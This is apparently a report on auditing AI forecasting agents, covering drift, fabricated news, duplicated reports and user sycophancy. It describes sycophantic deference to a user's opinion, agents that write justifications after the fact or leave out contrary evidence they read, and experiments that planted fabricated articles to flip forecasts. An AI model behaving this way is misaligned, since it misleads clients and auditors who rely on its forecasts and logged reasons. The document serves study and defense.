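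For the budget question, the neutral control might be an article about parliament's opening hours, and the redundant control might be another copy of the notice that announced the vote. A move after the neutral text suggests that the agent reacts to any new material, while a move after the redundant text suggests that it counts the same evidence twice. An agent that runs its own searches will probably move its forecast at least slightly after either text, so the auditor should compare these moves with how much its forecasts ordinarily vary between runs.

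Qwen3-8B did well on these controls, but seeing its previous assessment seriously biased its estimates. Zeng and Zhang compared these estimates with fresh ones for the same patients at the same moment, made without the previous assessment. The estimates made with it were 9.5 points higher on average, and they were further from the outcome in 46 per cent of cases and closer in 30 per cent. Noise alone would not push estimates in one direction. The model forecast poorly either way, with a Brier score of about 0.28, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about better systems. Seven other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters also made larger errors, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, when they could see their previous assessments.

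### What else the agent has been reading

An agent that follows hundreds of questions reads a lot that is irrelevant to any given one. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reading changes a model's answers. They asked six models whether they supported or opposed 51 political statements, on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. The models then either read texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers, or researched the same topics on the web. Finally, they answered the same questions again, without having been asked to change their positions.

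| Model | Answers changed after reading | Answers changed after web research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The same study reports much larger shifts after conversation. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its answers on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate. But its opponent was trying to persuade it, so only the reading and research results concern change without persuasion.

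Geng and colleagues think research had less effect because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. If so, a forecasting agent that clears raw pages from its context is partly protected from this shift. The shift kept growing as models read from 5,000 up to 80,000 tokens of two conservative books, but with two progressive books it appeared early or not at all. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, reports that more capable models often shifted more.

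Chance probably explains some of these changes. The study compares each model's answers before and after the reading, without comparing them to those of a copy that had read something neutral. GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent of its answers, but the share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. Many changes must have cancelled out, as random changes would. But the remaining shift follows the politics of the texts, which random variation wouldn't produce.

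The researchers also tested whether specific arguments were responsible. They blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, up to 200 of them. Grok 4's shift after conservative texts hardly changed, staying between 83 and 90 per cent on the ten questions tested. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its relevant content. However, when Grok 4 read only the related sentences, it shifted by 77 to 90 per cent, so those sentences alone were enough to produce most of the effect.

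Forecasts differ from political opinions because they have a right answer and usually rest on specific evidence. ForecastGym gives a closer example, a question about what Norway's central bank would decide in September 2026. All four models' forecasts drifted down as the models kept emphasizing softer inflation in their notes. The market rose over the same period, and the bank raised interest rates. The accumulated text in this case was about the question, but the notes repeated one reading of it.

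To test whether unrelated reading moves the budget forecast, an auditor prepares two copies of the agent's context with identical evidence about the budget. One contains only that evidence, and the other also contains everything the agent read that week for its other questions. If the average forecasts from the two copies differ by more than the threshold, the unrelated reading has moved the forecast. To test the effect of the notes, the auditor replaces them with the original articles and runs the agent again.

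### Answering the same question again

*From Drift to Coherence* removes outside reading altogether. Its method, "prompted predictive resampling", works as follows:

1. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and an instruction to answer it many times in a row, with one letter per line.
2. Before each answer, the researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each letter.
3. The model picks a letter at random according to those probabilities, and the letter stays in its context.
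4. The researchers repeat the whole sequence many times and average the probabilities at each position.

The model's own answers contain no new information about the world, so by the martingale property the average over many sequences should stay where it started. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average instead moved noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

Answers that settle are not necessarily accurate. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78 per cent of the time when asked directly but only 50 per cent of the time when the researchers took the most frequent answer from long sequences. In the simpler of the paper's two remedies, the researchers first ask the question several times in separate conversations and then put those "seed" answers into the prompt. With five seed answers, the early movement shrank and accuracy returned to 78 per cent.

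The other remedy is additional training. The model is trained to give, from an early position, the average probabilities it would otherwise reach at a later one. This reduced the movement further in both Llama and a second small model, OLMo 3 7B. *From Drift to Coherence* reports a drastic improvement in calibration in its conference summary, but the detailed results for Llama are mixed. On science exam questions, Llama's calibration error was 0.125 when the researchers asked directly. After training, it was 0.085 with five seed answers but 0.194 with one.

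A forecasting agent that reopens a question every morning and reads a list of its past forecasts is in a similar position. But it states probabilities instead of picking letters, and news arrives between answers, so its forecasts may not also settle after five answers. The auditor can check by asking for the forecast ten times in one session with no new material, repeating this in many sessions, and comparing the average first answer with the average tenth. If the averages differ, an operator could try the equivalent of seed answers by starting the forecast's notes with several independent forecasts instead of one.

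### A new model, prompt or search tool

Operators improve their systems while forecasts are still open, and the resulting changes in the forecasts can look like responses to new evidence. Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same saved research and the same prompt on 1,417 questions. The Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129, so the forecasts changed even though the evidence didn't. Editing the prompt had a slightly larger effect. With the same research, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 with a plain prompt and 0.129 with one that included forecasting advice.

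Suppose the operator switches models on Wednesday, in the same week that a small party promises to vote for the budget. The forecast goes from 0.55 to 0.70. To find out how much of this is news, the auditor runs both models on the evidence saved on Monday and on Thursday, several times each:

| | Monday's evidence | Thursday's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| New model | 0.63 | 0.70 |

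The news accounts for seven points and the new model for eight. The log should therefore contain two entries, one from 0.55 to 0.63 marked as a change of system and one from 0.63 to 0.70 marked as a response to the promise. With a single entry, the implied likelihood ratio of the promise would be 1.91 instead of 1.37, and a client might believe that the party's votes matter more than they do. The operator has to compare the two models at the changeover, while both are still available.

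Changing an agent's search tool can affect its accuracy more than changing its model. Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the results of four search services in turn, and its Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255. When they gave four different models the same results, the scores ranged only from 0.217 to 0.244. Most of the gap between services came from the weakest one, Serper, and scores with the other three were within 0.006 of each other. Even so, the services found largely different pages, with four in five web addresses coming from only one service.

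Auditors can't repeat old searches exactly, because the web has changed. Tao and colleagues re-ran searches for 60 settled questions and told the search services to return only pages published before the forecast date. The results still nearly revealed the outcome for 43 per cent of the questions with Serper, 60 per cent with Tavily and 92 per cent with Exa. An operator who plans to change search tools should run the old and new tools on the same open questions for a week or two and save what each returns.

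Some system changes go unannounced, and a supplier may alter a model without changing its name. Re-running a fixed set of saved contexts every week would help the auditor detect such changes. If the average forecasts on that set jump, something other than the news has changed.

### Forecasts that should fall when nothing happens

Consider the question of whether a finance minister will resign by the end of the year. On 1 January the agent puts the probability at 0.30, and no particular month looks riskier than another. This is a constant hazard, where "hazard" means the chance that the event happens in the next period if it hasn't happened yet. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) compares the resulting curve to radioactive decay. With a monthly hazard $h$, the minister survives all twelve months with probability $(1-h)^{12}$, so

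$$(1-h)^{12}=0.70\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=1-0.70^{1/12}=0.029$$

The chance of a resignation is about 2.9 per cent a month. When $m$ months remain and the minister is still in office, the forecast should be

$$p=1-(1-h)^m=1-0.70^{m/12}$$

A forecast of 0.30 that the minister will resign this year should fall to 0.28 after one quiet month, 0.16 after six and 0.09 after nine. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The chance of a resignation in January is 0.029, so if the minister is going to resign this year, the chance that January passes quietly is 1 − 0.029/0.30 = 0.90. If not, it's 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.90, which lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.39 and the probability from 0.30 to 0.28.

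An auditor would be wrong to treat that fall as drift. The opposite mistake, accepting a forecast that stays at 0.30, is easier to make because the forecast looks stable. With three months left, 0.30 implies a monthly hazard of 11 per cent, nearly four times the original figure. If the log contains no news that justifies the increase, the agent has failed to update.

Many events don't have a constant hazard. *Decay Functions*, a blog post about building a forecasting bot, contrasts a ceasefire, which is most likely to collapse in its first days or weeks, with talks on a government's debt limit, where both sides hold out until the deadline. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), on the risk that hackers exploit software flaws, uses a standard formula, the Weibull model, that covers these cases with one extra number, $k$. If $P$ is the original probability and $f$ is the fraction of the time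 that has passed, it gives

$$p=1-(1-P)^{\,1-f^{k}}$$

The hazard is constant when $k=1$, falls over time when $k$ is smaller, and rises when $k$ is larger. For an original forecast of 0.30 over a year:

| Quiet months so far | Risk highest early ($k=0.5$) | Constant risk ($k=1$) | Risk highest late ($k=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

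After six months, any forecast from 0.10 to 0.27 could be correct, depending on what the agent assumed about timing, so the auditor needs to know that assumption. The best place to record it is the log entry for the first version. *Decay Functions* has a language model choose the timing pattern from the wording of the question, with constant hazard as the default. It then uses a shortcut, reducing the probability in proportion to the time elapsed, so that a quarter of it is gone after a quarter of the time. This works for small probabilities, but it cuts a forecast of 0.90 to 0.45 at the halfway point, when the correct figure under constant hazard is 0.68.

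A fixed date also changes the pattern. If parliament will vote on the budget on 28 June, quiet weeks in May might reveal little about the result, and the forecast should hardly move until the vote. Other forecasts should rise, such as the probability that the minister stays in office all year, which should go from 0.70 in January to 0.84 in July. If a question covers the next thirty days and starts afresh each morning, it has no fixed deadline, so the forecast needn't decay at all.

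To test an agent for decay, the auditor can take one saved context, change only the date, and add a note that a thorough search found nothing. The note is needed because a lack of news is evidence only if the agent would have found the news. Monthly steps of two points are far below the threshold for a single run, so the auditor should move the date by several months or average over many questions. If the forecast for the minister's resignation is still near 0.30 when the context is dated 1 October, the agent is ignoring the deadline.

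## Fabricated news, repeated claims and pressure from users

An agent can weigh every article correctly and still produce a bad forecast if one of them is fabricated. This makes manipulation harder to audit than anchoring or drift. Auditors can expose anchoring by having the agent make a fresh forecast without seeing its old number. But the agent still reads the false article, so the fresh forecast will probably match the manipulated one, however many times the agent repeats it.

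A careful forecaster allows for invention when judging how strong a report is. Take the promise from the largest opposition party again, with a probability of 0.46 if the budget is going to pass and 0.10 if it isn't. At face value, a report of it moves the forecast from 0.55 to 0.85. Now suppose that, when there is no real promise, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody invents one. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.6 to

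$$\frac{0.46+0.54\times0.05}{0.10+0.90\times0.05}=\frac{0.487}{0.145}=3.4$$

and the forecast should rise only to 0.80. If the chance of invention is 20 per cent, the ratio is 2.0 and the right forecast is 0.71. The agent therefore needs an idea of how often people invent stories of this kind, which it can't get from the article. The chance is presumably higher when somebody has a large bet on the budget.

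### How far one false article moves a forecast

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested this on 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. They used five models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. All the tests ran on private archives of real news, so nothing false reached the web.

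The simplest systems in the study search the archive once and forecast from five short passages. The researchers made each forecast with real news only, then repeated it with one of the five passages taken from a fabricated article supporting a direction chosen in advance. Of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82 per cent on the stock questions and 74 per cent on the market questions switched to the article's side. Running the system again on the same real news reversed 17 per cent of the stock forecasts. Among the market questions, opposing forecasts switched most often on politics (88 per cent) and least often on sports (51 per cent).

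Any new article might move a forecast, so the researchers also put a genuine one in the same position, on a separate set of questions:

| | Fabricated article | Genuine article |
|---|---|---|
| Stock decisions that changed | 64% | 22% |
| Market forecasts that crossed 0.50 | 52% | 17% |
| Median move in the stock forecast | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |

Genuine articles changed about a third as many decisions as fabricated ones. However, the fabricated articles made a strong claim about the exact question, and the researchers didn't match the genuine ones for strength. A true report of an equally important event might well have moved the forecasts as much.

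Asking the models to spot fabrications helped little. When they judged each passage separately, they flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated ones but also 46 per cent of the genuine ones, because they could not check events that happened after their training. If one article in a hundred is fabricated, an article flagged by such a model has only about a 2 per cent chance of being fabricated.

Larger systems search more thoroughly, which also makes them more likely to find a false article. In one such system, the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, several agents research a question separately, and a supervisor then runs further searches to settle their disagreements and check their facts (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and Stadie, the latter an author of both papers, used published descriptions to rebuild this system and one from xAI. On 60 stock questions, the two systems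 found the false article in about 90 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for a single search. When the researchers made sure that every system read the article, the larger systems reversed 54 and 60 per cent of the forecasts that had disagreed with it, compared with 80 per cent for the simple systems. Each agent in the larger systems read about 22 passages instead of five, so the false article made up a smaller share of what it read. With Grok 4.20 as the model, though, both larger systems reversed more than 90 per cent.

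In 29 per cent of the affected runs, the AIA supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. Filtering out suspicious passages before the agent makes a forecast helps, but it is not enough.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested much weaker forecasters, built on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 settled ForecastBench questions. Their controls are useful for an audit. Two runs on the same real news differed by an average of 0.06, and 12 per cent of the forecasts crossed 0.50 by chance. The researchers also added five balanced articles to each question as a placebo, without which an auditor would overestimate the effect of false news. Of the basic forecaster's forecasts that started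 below 0.50, 30 per cent rose above it with the placebo and 74 per cent with five fabricated articles arguing for "yes", so the fabricated content accounts for about 44 percentage points. After the placebo's effect is subtracted, five false articles moved forecasts towards their side by 0.13 to 0.23 on average, depending on the forecaster and the direction.

The basic forecaster's average shift was about the same, 0.21 or 0.22, whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site as the publisher. By contrast, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even if nothing confirms the claim. Neither result is a reason for an operator to rely on the agent's judgement of a label.

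### Why average accuracy can miss it

On the stock questions, Zhang and Stadie's simple systems predicted the direction correctly 48 per cent of the time with real news and 52 per cent with the false article, a difference within the noise. But accuracy fell from 50 to 15 per cent where the article's direction turned out to be wrong, and rose from 46 to 86 per cent where it turned out to be right. These changes cancelled out because the direction the researchers chose for the article was right about half the time. With the false article, the forecasts mostly repeated that direction. The average error in the predicted return, a finer measure, grew by 0.27 percentage points.

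Lu and Zhang's results depend even more on which way the articles argued. When the articles argued against the forecaster's original answer, the Brier score of their strongest forecaster worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. When the articles always argued for "no", the score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177. Because 85 per cent of the questions ended in "no", pushing a forecast down would usually have improved its score.

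An auditor can learn more from the update log than from the scores. In Zhang and Stadie's simple system, 95 per cent of the written rationales cited the invented event as the reason for the forecast, and only 6 per cent expressed doubt about it. The auditor would therefore find a large revision based on one new source, with no other report of the event. True breaking news looks the same for the first few hours. Zhang and Stadie conclude that operators should monitor the evidence rather than the forecasts.

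### One report counted three times

Nobody needs to invent anything for an agent to overrate a story. In the budget history, counting one newspaper's report three times raised its likelihood ratio from 1.24 to 1.91. The correct ratio for the three articles $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ together is

$$\frac{P(A_1\mid\text{pass})}{P(A_1\mid\text{fail})}\times\frac{P(A_2\mid A_1,\text{pass})}{P(A_2\mid A_1,\text{fail})}\times\frac{P(A_3\mid A_1,A_2,\text{pass})}{P(A_3\mid A_1,A_2,\text{fail})}$$

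Once the first article is out, the other papers reprint it whether or not the budget will pass. The second and third factors are therefore 1, and the product stays at 1.24, so the forecast should rise from 0.55 to 0.60, not 0.70.

Between copies and independent reports, there are many intermediate cases. Three reporters might interview the same party spokesman separately. If he is lying they will all be wrong, but if one of them misheard him, the other two will correct the mistake. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such reports are worth when each is right 65 per cent of the time. They measured dependence as the correlation between one report being right and another being right. The weights are nearly the same for weaker reports like those in the budget example:

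| Correlation between the reports | Number of independent reports that three are worth | Combined ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3 | 1.91 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1.24 | 0.60 |

So the rule "count each source once" is exactly right for copies but discards evidence in every other case. Shao and colleagues gave models this rule as an instruction on 2,976 artificial problems whose prompts stated how the reports depended on each other. In the 744 problems where the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their answers moved further from the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse on those problems, but it did better when the reports were copies. An operator who adds this rule to a prompt should check that the agent applies it only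 to copies.

Copies are common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) matched 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample contained only about 28 per cent of the full collection, so many articles' near-copies were missing. Most of the matched pairs in a labelled sample were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

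The same researchers showed four models false claims about invented people, either in one report or in three identical reports from different outlets. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted as true:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
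| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note hardly affected them. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account but then accepted too few claims. Three copies should count as much as one report, and it had accepted claims with one report 64 per cent of the time. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note made Gemini reject true claims too. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini chose it for every false claim that came with the note. The models are older and the task is artificial, and an agent that states probabilities may handle copies better.

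### When the client has an opinion

The person who uses the forecast can also influence it. A client who writes "I think the budget will pass" may get a higher probability because the agent tends to agree with users, which is called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which a user's unsupported opinion led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. But a user's opinion can be evidence, so an agent that gives it some weight isn't necessarily being sycophantic.

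Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by changing who holds the opinion. They ask the model for a probability three times with the same evidence: once with no opinion in the prompt, once with an opinion from a stranger with a common first name, and once with the same opinion from the user. The move from the first answer to the second is the model's reaction to an opinion as such. The sycophantic part is the further move from the second answer to the third, in log-odds:

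$$\text{user effect}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{stranger}}}{1-p_{\text{stranger}}}$$

The researchers applied the method to predictions of how conversations would end, moral judgements, and judgements of what is acceptable in different cultures. The last column shows what each user effect would do to a budget forecast of 0.55:

| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | User effect | 0.55 becomes |
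|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

All six user effects were statistically significant. A test without the stranger would have exaggerated GPT-4o mini's sycophancy, because most of its reaction was to the presence of any opinion. The sizes of the effects depend partly on the method. Llama 3.2 1B's effect fell to 0.35 when the researchers took five answers to each question instead of one.

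Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for the likelihoods and used them to calculate the answer Bayes' rule required. The user's opinion generally moved a model further from that answer if it had already overreacted to the evidence, and closer if it had underreacted. For GPT-4o mini these effects almost cancelled out, so a check of its average error would have missed its sycophancy.

None of the tasks involved following the news, and the models are well behind those that people now use for forecasting. An auditor can still use the same design by making three copies of a saved context, adding no opinion to the first, "Maria thinks the budget will pass" to the second and "I think the budget will pass" to the third, and running each many times. If the average forecasts are 0.55, 0.58 and 0.66, the user effect is the difference between the second and third, which is 0.34 in log-odds. The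 agent has then treated the fact that the opinion is the user's rather than Maria's as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4.

The comparison is fair only if the client and Maria are equally well informed. A client who works in the finance ministry deserves more weight than a stranger, so Maria should be described as working there too. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) varies the user's claimed expertise for a similar reason, to separate deference to authority from simple agreement with the user.

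### Tracing and removing a source

The first check on a suspicious revision is to use the provenance fields in the log to see whether its sources share an origin. Software can do some of this work. The matching program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals. It misses articles that report the same story in new words, so a person still has to look for phrases such as "according to" and for quotations that all come from one interview.

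Removing the copies that software can find is already worthwhile. Metales and colleagues inserted copied false claims into a stream of real news. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from at least 57 per cent to 9 per cent. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

An auditor shouldn't decide which sources depend on each other by checking which ones disagree with the most popular answer. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) explains that this becomes circular when most of the sources are copies. Their claim is then the most popular answer, and the one independent source that contradicts it appears to be wrong.

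The next check is the source-removal test, in which the auditor re-runs the agent from its saved context without the newspaper's report, its copies, or any notes the agent based on the report. Suppose the forecast rose from 0.55 to 0.70 after the report, but averages 0.56 without it. In log-odds, the revision was 0.65 and removing the report takes away 0.61, so about 94 per cent of the revision depended on that source.

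Deleting the text is better than telling the agent to ignore it. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), eight models received a new value to replace one given earlier in a conversation. Four turns later, the original mention of the old value still substantially affected their answers. The auditor also shouldn't add a denial, because that would be new evidence against the budget. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* defines withdrawing a claim as removing it without asserting its opposite.

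Removing sources one at a time can mislead when two independent reports support the same conclusion. If either would have been enough to persuade the agent, removing only one changes little, so both look unimportant. The auditor should then remove them together. The test shows how much the forecast depends on a source, and therefore which source is worth checking, for example by calling the party's press office, but it can't show whether a report is true.

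The third check is a rule that holds large revisions for review when they depend on one source. An operator could apply it to any revision that is larger than chance would explain and mostly disappears when one original source and its copies are removed. Zhang and Stadie suggest a similar rule for the AIA supervisor, which already recorded its doubts about single reports but had no rule for acting on them.

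The reviewer needs information that the agent didn't have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) discusses "correlation neglect", people's tendency to treat two overlapping sources as independent confirmation. If a reviewer agrees with the agent's forecast after reading the same newspaper report as the agent, that agreement adds no independent evidence for the forecast.

### A gate between the evidence and the forecast

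Researchers at the University of Liverpool propose to build such checks into the agent's software. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe EB-MAS, short for "Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System". The language model proposes a change to a stored belief and lists its evidence. The software then traces the sources to their origins, so that several articles with one origin share a single line of support, and it can accept the change, reduce it, reject it, or hold it until somebody verifies the evidence. The largest change it allows is

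$$B=\eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the evidence from 0 to 1, including its independence, $u$ is the uncertainty about the claim, $r$ measures signs of pressure such as urgency or unsupported repetition, and $\eta$ is a scale that the operator sets. With $\eta=0.5$, $Q=0.4$, $u=0.3$ and $r=0.2$, the limit is 0.11. A proposed move from 0.55 to 0.70 would stop at 0.66.

The formula is flawed for probability forecasts because its limit shrinks as uncertainty grows, while Bayes' rule moves uncertain forecasts furthest given the same evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.91 raises a forecast of 0.50 by 16 percentage points and a forecast of 0.95 by 2. An operator would do better to limit the change in log-odds and leave out $u$.

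The evidence for the gate comes from other kinds of task. In the first simulations, the researchers assumed how beliefs respond to manipulation, so the results mainly illustrate the idea. In a later test, a GPT-4o mini agent received misleading updates over four rounds, some of them repeated claims with a common origin. The agent accepted 74 of 240 misleading updates without protection and none with the gate, which also blocked none of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. A simple list of trusted sources let 24 misleading updates through.

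When the researchers switched off the checks for shared origins and for many small changes adding up, the count returned to 74. They switched off both checks at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes. The test materials came with records of where each claim originated, which news articles rarely have. Li and colleagues leave forged and ambiguous records for future experiments.

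Another test used deceptive requests that combined images and text, and the researchers could adjust how strict the gate was. At one setting, 6.7 per cent of deceptive cases led to unsafe answers and the gate wrongly blocked 3.0 per cent of harmless ones. At a much stricter setting, the share of deceptive cases that led to unsafe answers fell to 1.8 per cent, but the share of harmless cases wrongly blocked rose to 18.7 per cent. A gate on forecasts would face the same trade-off, and a stricter one would block more genuine news.

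### The price of delaying true news

Most important stories begin with one report, so requiring a second source delays the news that a client most wants. Zhang and Stadie measured a related problem with a filter that asked a model to remove suspicious passages. It discarded 34 per cent of the genuine passages and 47 per cent of the genuine fresh articles in the control tests. They note that nobody has measured how much genuine news a forecaster would lose by requiring independent confirmation.

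A rough calculation helps to set the rule. Suppose an agent takes reports at face value and wants to move from 0.55 to 0.70. A fraction $f$ of such reports are false and carry no information, in which case 0.55 was right. For the rest, 0.70 is right. The expected damage to the Brier score while the operator waits for confirmation is:

| What the client sees | Expected damage | If 10% of the reports are false |
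|---|---|---|
| The full move, 0.70 | $f\times0.0225$ | 0.0023 |
| The old forecast, 0.55 | $(1-f)\times0.0225$ | 0.0203 |
| A discounted move, $0.55+0.15(1-f)$ | $f(1-f)\times0.0225$ | 0.0020 |

Holding the forecast at 0.55 is better than publishing 0.70 only if more than half of the held reports are false. The discounted forecast, 0.685 in this example, is better than both. So unless false reports are very common, an operator should publish most of the change immediately, note that it rests on one source, and review it afterwards.

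The calculation gives equal weight to all errors of the same size, but clients care more about some than others. A client about to make an irreversible investment may gladly wait a day for a second source. Manipulators will also target the questions with the most money at stake, so $f$ is probably higher for those questions than for the agent's ordinary news. A strict hold makes most sense on those questions, with a time limit so that the forecast doesn't stay at 0.55 until the vote.

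## Checking the reasons an agent gives for an update

The stated reason is one of the least reliable fields in an update log, because the agent writes it about itself. An auditor needs to know whether the cited evidence is real, whether it supports a change of that size, and whether it caused the change. Evidence can pass the first two checks without having caused the change. For example, an agent could copy a betting market's price and then easily find a real news story that supports the change.

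### Two log entries for one revision

Suppose the budget forecast moves from 0.55 to 0.70 after a small opposition party promises its votes. The agent could log this revision badly or well:

| | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Several outlets report growing support" | The party's statement of 12 June, with a saved copy; two articles that repeat it, marked as copies |
| Link to the forecast | "This makes passage more likely" | "The party's six seats give the government a majority of two. Such a promise is about 1.9 times as likely if the budget is going to pass" |
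| Contrary evidence | None | "The deputy leader attacked the budget on 10 June" |
| What would undo the move | None | "Back to about 0.55 if the party withdraws its promise" |

Both entries record the same move, so they will get the same Brier score whatever parliament does. But an auditor can check the good entry by opening the party's statement and counting the seats, and can dispute the figure of 1.9. The bad entry would fit almost any rise, whether to 0.60 or 0.85. The good entry could still mislead, because the agent might have settled on 0.70 for some other reason and written a careful justification afterwards.

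### Real evidence with the wrong weight

A saved copy of the page is enough to show that a quotation is genuine, but judging how much it should count is harder. Liptay and colleagues describe a question about whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of 2025. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, forecast 72 per cent, but no qualifying strike took place. Its main evidence was a threat by the union's president that the next phase would be total. He did make the threat, but he said at the same press conference that the union would meet again to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final analysis.

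An auditor who checked only the cited quotation would have found nothing wrong. To find the omission, the auditor would need a log that also lists what the agent read but didn't use. Human experts reviewed 130 of this agent's worst forecasts and found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24, often about whether leaders would do what they had announced.

In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) scored agents' evidence separately from their forecasts on settled questions. Agents that could search an archive chose the right answer 68.8 per cent of the time. Of the sources they cited, 62.9 per cent also appeared in a reference set that another agent had compiled once the outcome was known. Also requiring the agents to draw a graph of causes didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that agents can find relevant evidence and still fail to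 turn it into calibrated probabilities.

### The SEIPH rubric

Checking every logged reason by hand would take too long when an agent keeps hundreds of forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* uses a language model to check them against a rubric called SEIPH, named after its five dimensions: search, evidence, inference, probability and history. The judge, GLM-5.2, scores one segment of research at a time. A segment usually ends when the agent rewrites its belief state. The judge's input includes the question, the agent's searches and reasoning, and the belief states before and after, but never the outcome. Its instructions tell it not to make its own forecast.

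Each dimension has three criteria, and the judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The last column below shows possible marks for a segment in which the agent counted one newspaper report three times and moved the budget forecast from 0.55 to 0.70 instead of 0.60:

| Dimension | What the three criteria require | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Look for facts that could change the forecast; cover the main open issues; stop when results repeat | 2, 2, 1 |
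| Evidence | Use identifiable, authoritative sources; check that they are current and concern the right event; don't count copies as independent | 2, 2, 0 |
| Inference | Separate facts from assumptions; consider competing scenarios; explain how the evidence could lead to the outcome | 2, 1, 2 |
| Probability | Rank the options as the evidence does; base the level on something such as a past frequency; change it in proportion to the new evidence | 2, 1, 0 |
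| History | Keep notes that match the sources; preserve conflicts and uncertainty; pass on what the next segment needs | 2, 2, 2 |

The software divides each dimension's marks by 6 and averages the five results. Here that gives

$$U=\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{5}{6}+\frac{4}{6}+\frac{5}{6}+\frac{3}{6}+\frac{6}{6}\right)=0.77$$

A gate then checks for fatal errors. The segment scores −1, regardless of its other marks, if the agent invented a fact, distorted the evidence in its belief state, switched to a different event or date, used a leaked outcome or gave an invalid set of probabilities. Otherwise, the segment keeps its score of 0.77.

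The third probability criterion matters most for auditing revisions. The judge compares the change in the forecast with the new evidence. An agent that finds nothing relevant and keeps its old number can get full marks if that number had a good basis. An agent that revises its forecast after reconsidering an old source can also get full marks, even with no new search result. The judge gives 0 for a concrete change that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support.

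The judge has only three possible marks and no forecast of its own, so it can penalize a wild jump but can't determine whether 0.70 was better than 0.65. The total score also barely reflects an unjustified revision. Each criterion is worth 2 of the 30 marks, so a completely unjustified revision lowers the score by at most 0.067. In the example, full marks for handling copies and for the size of the move would raise the score only from 0.77 to 0.90. An auditor should therefore read those two marks separately from the total.

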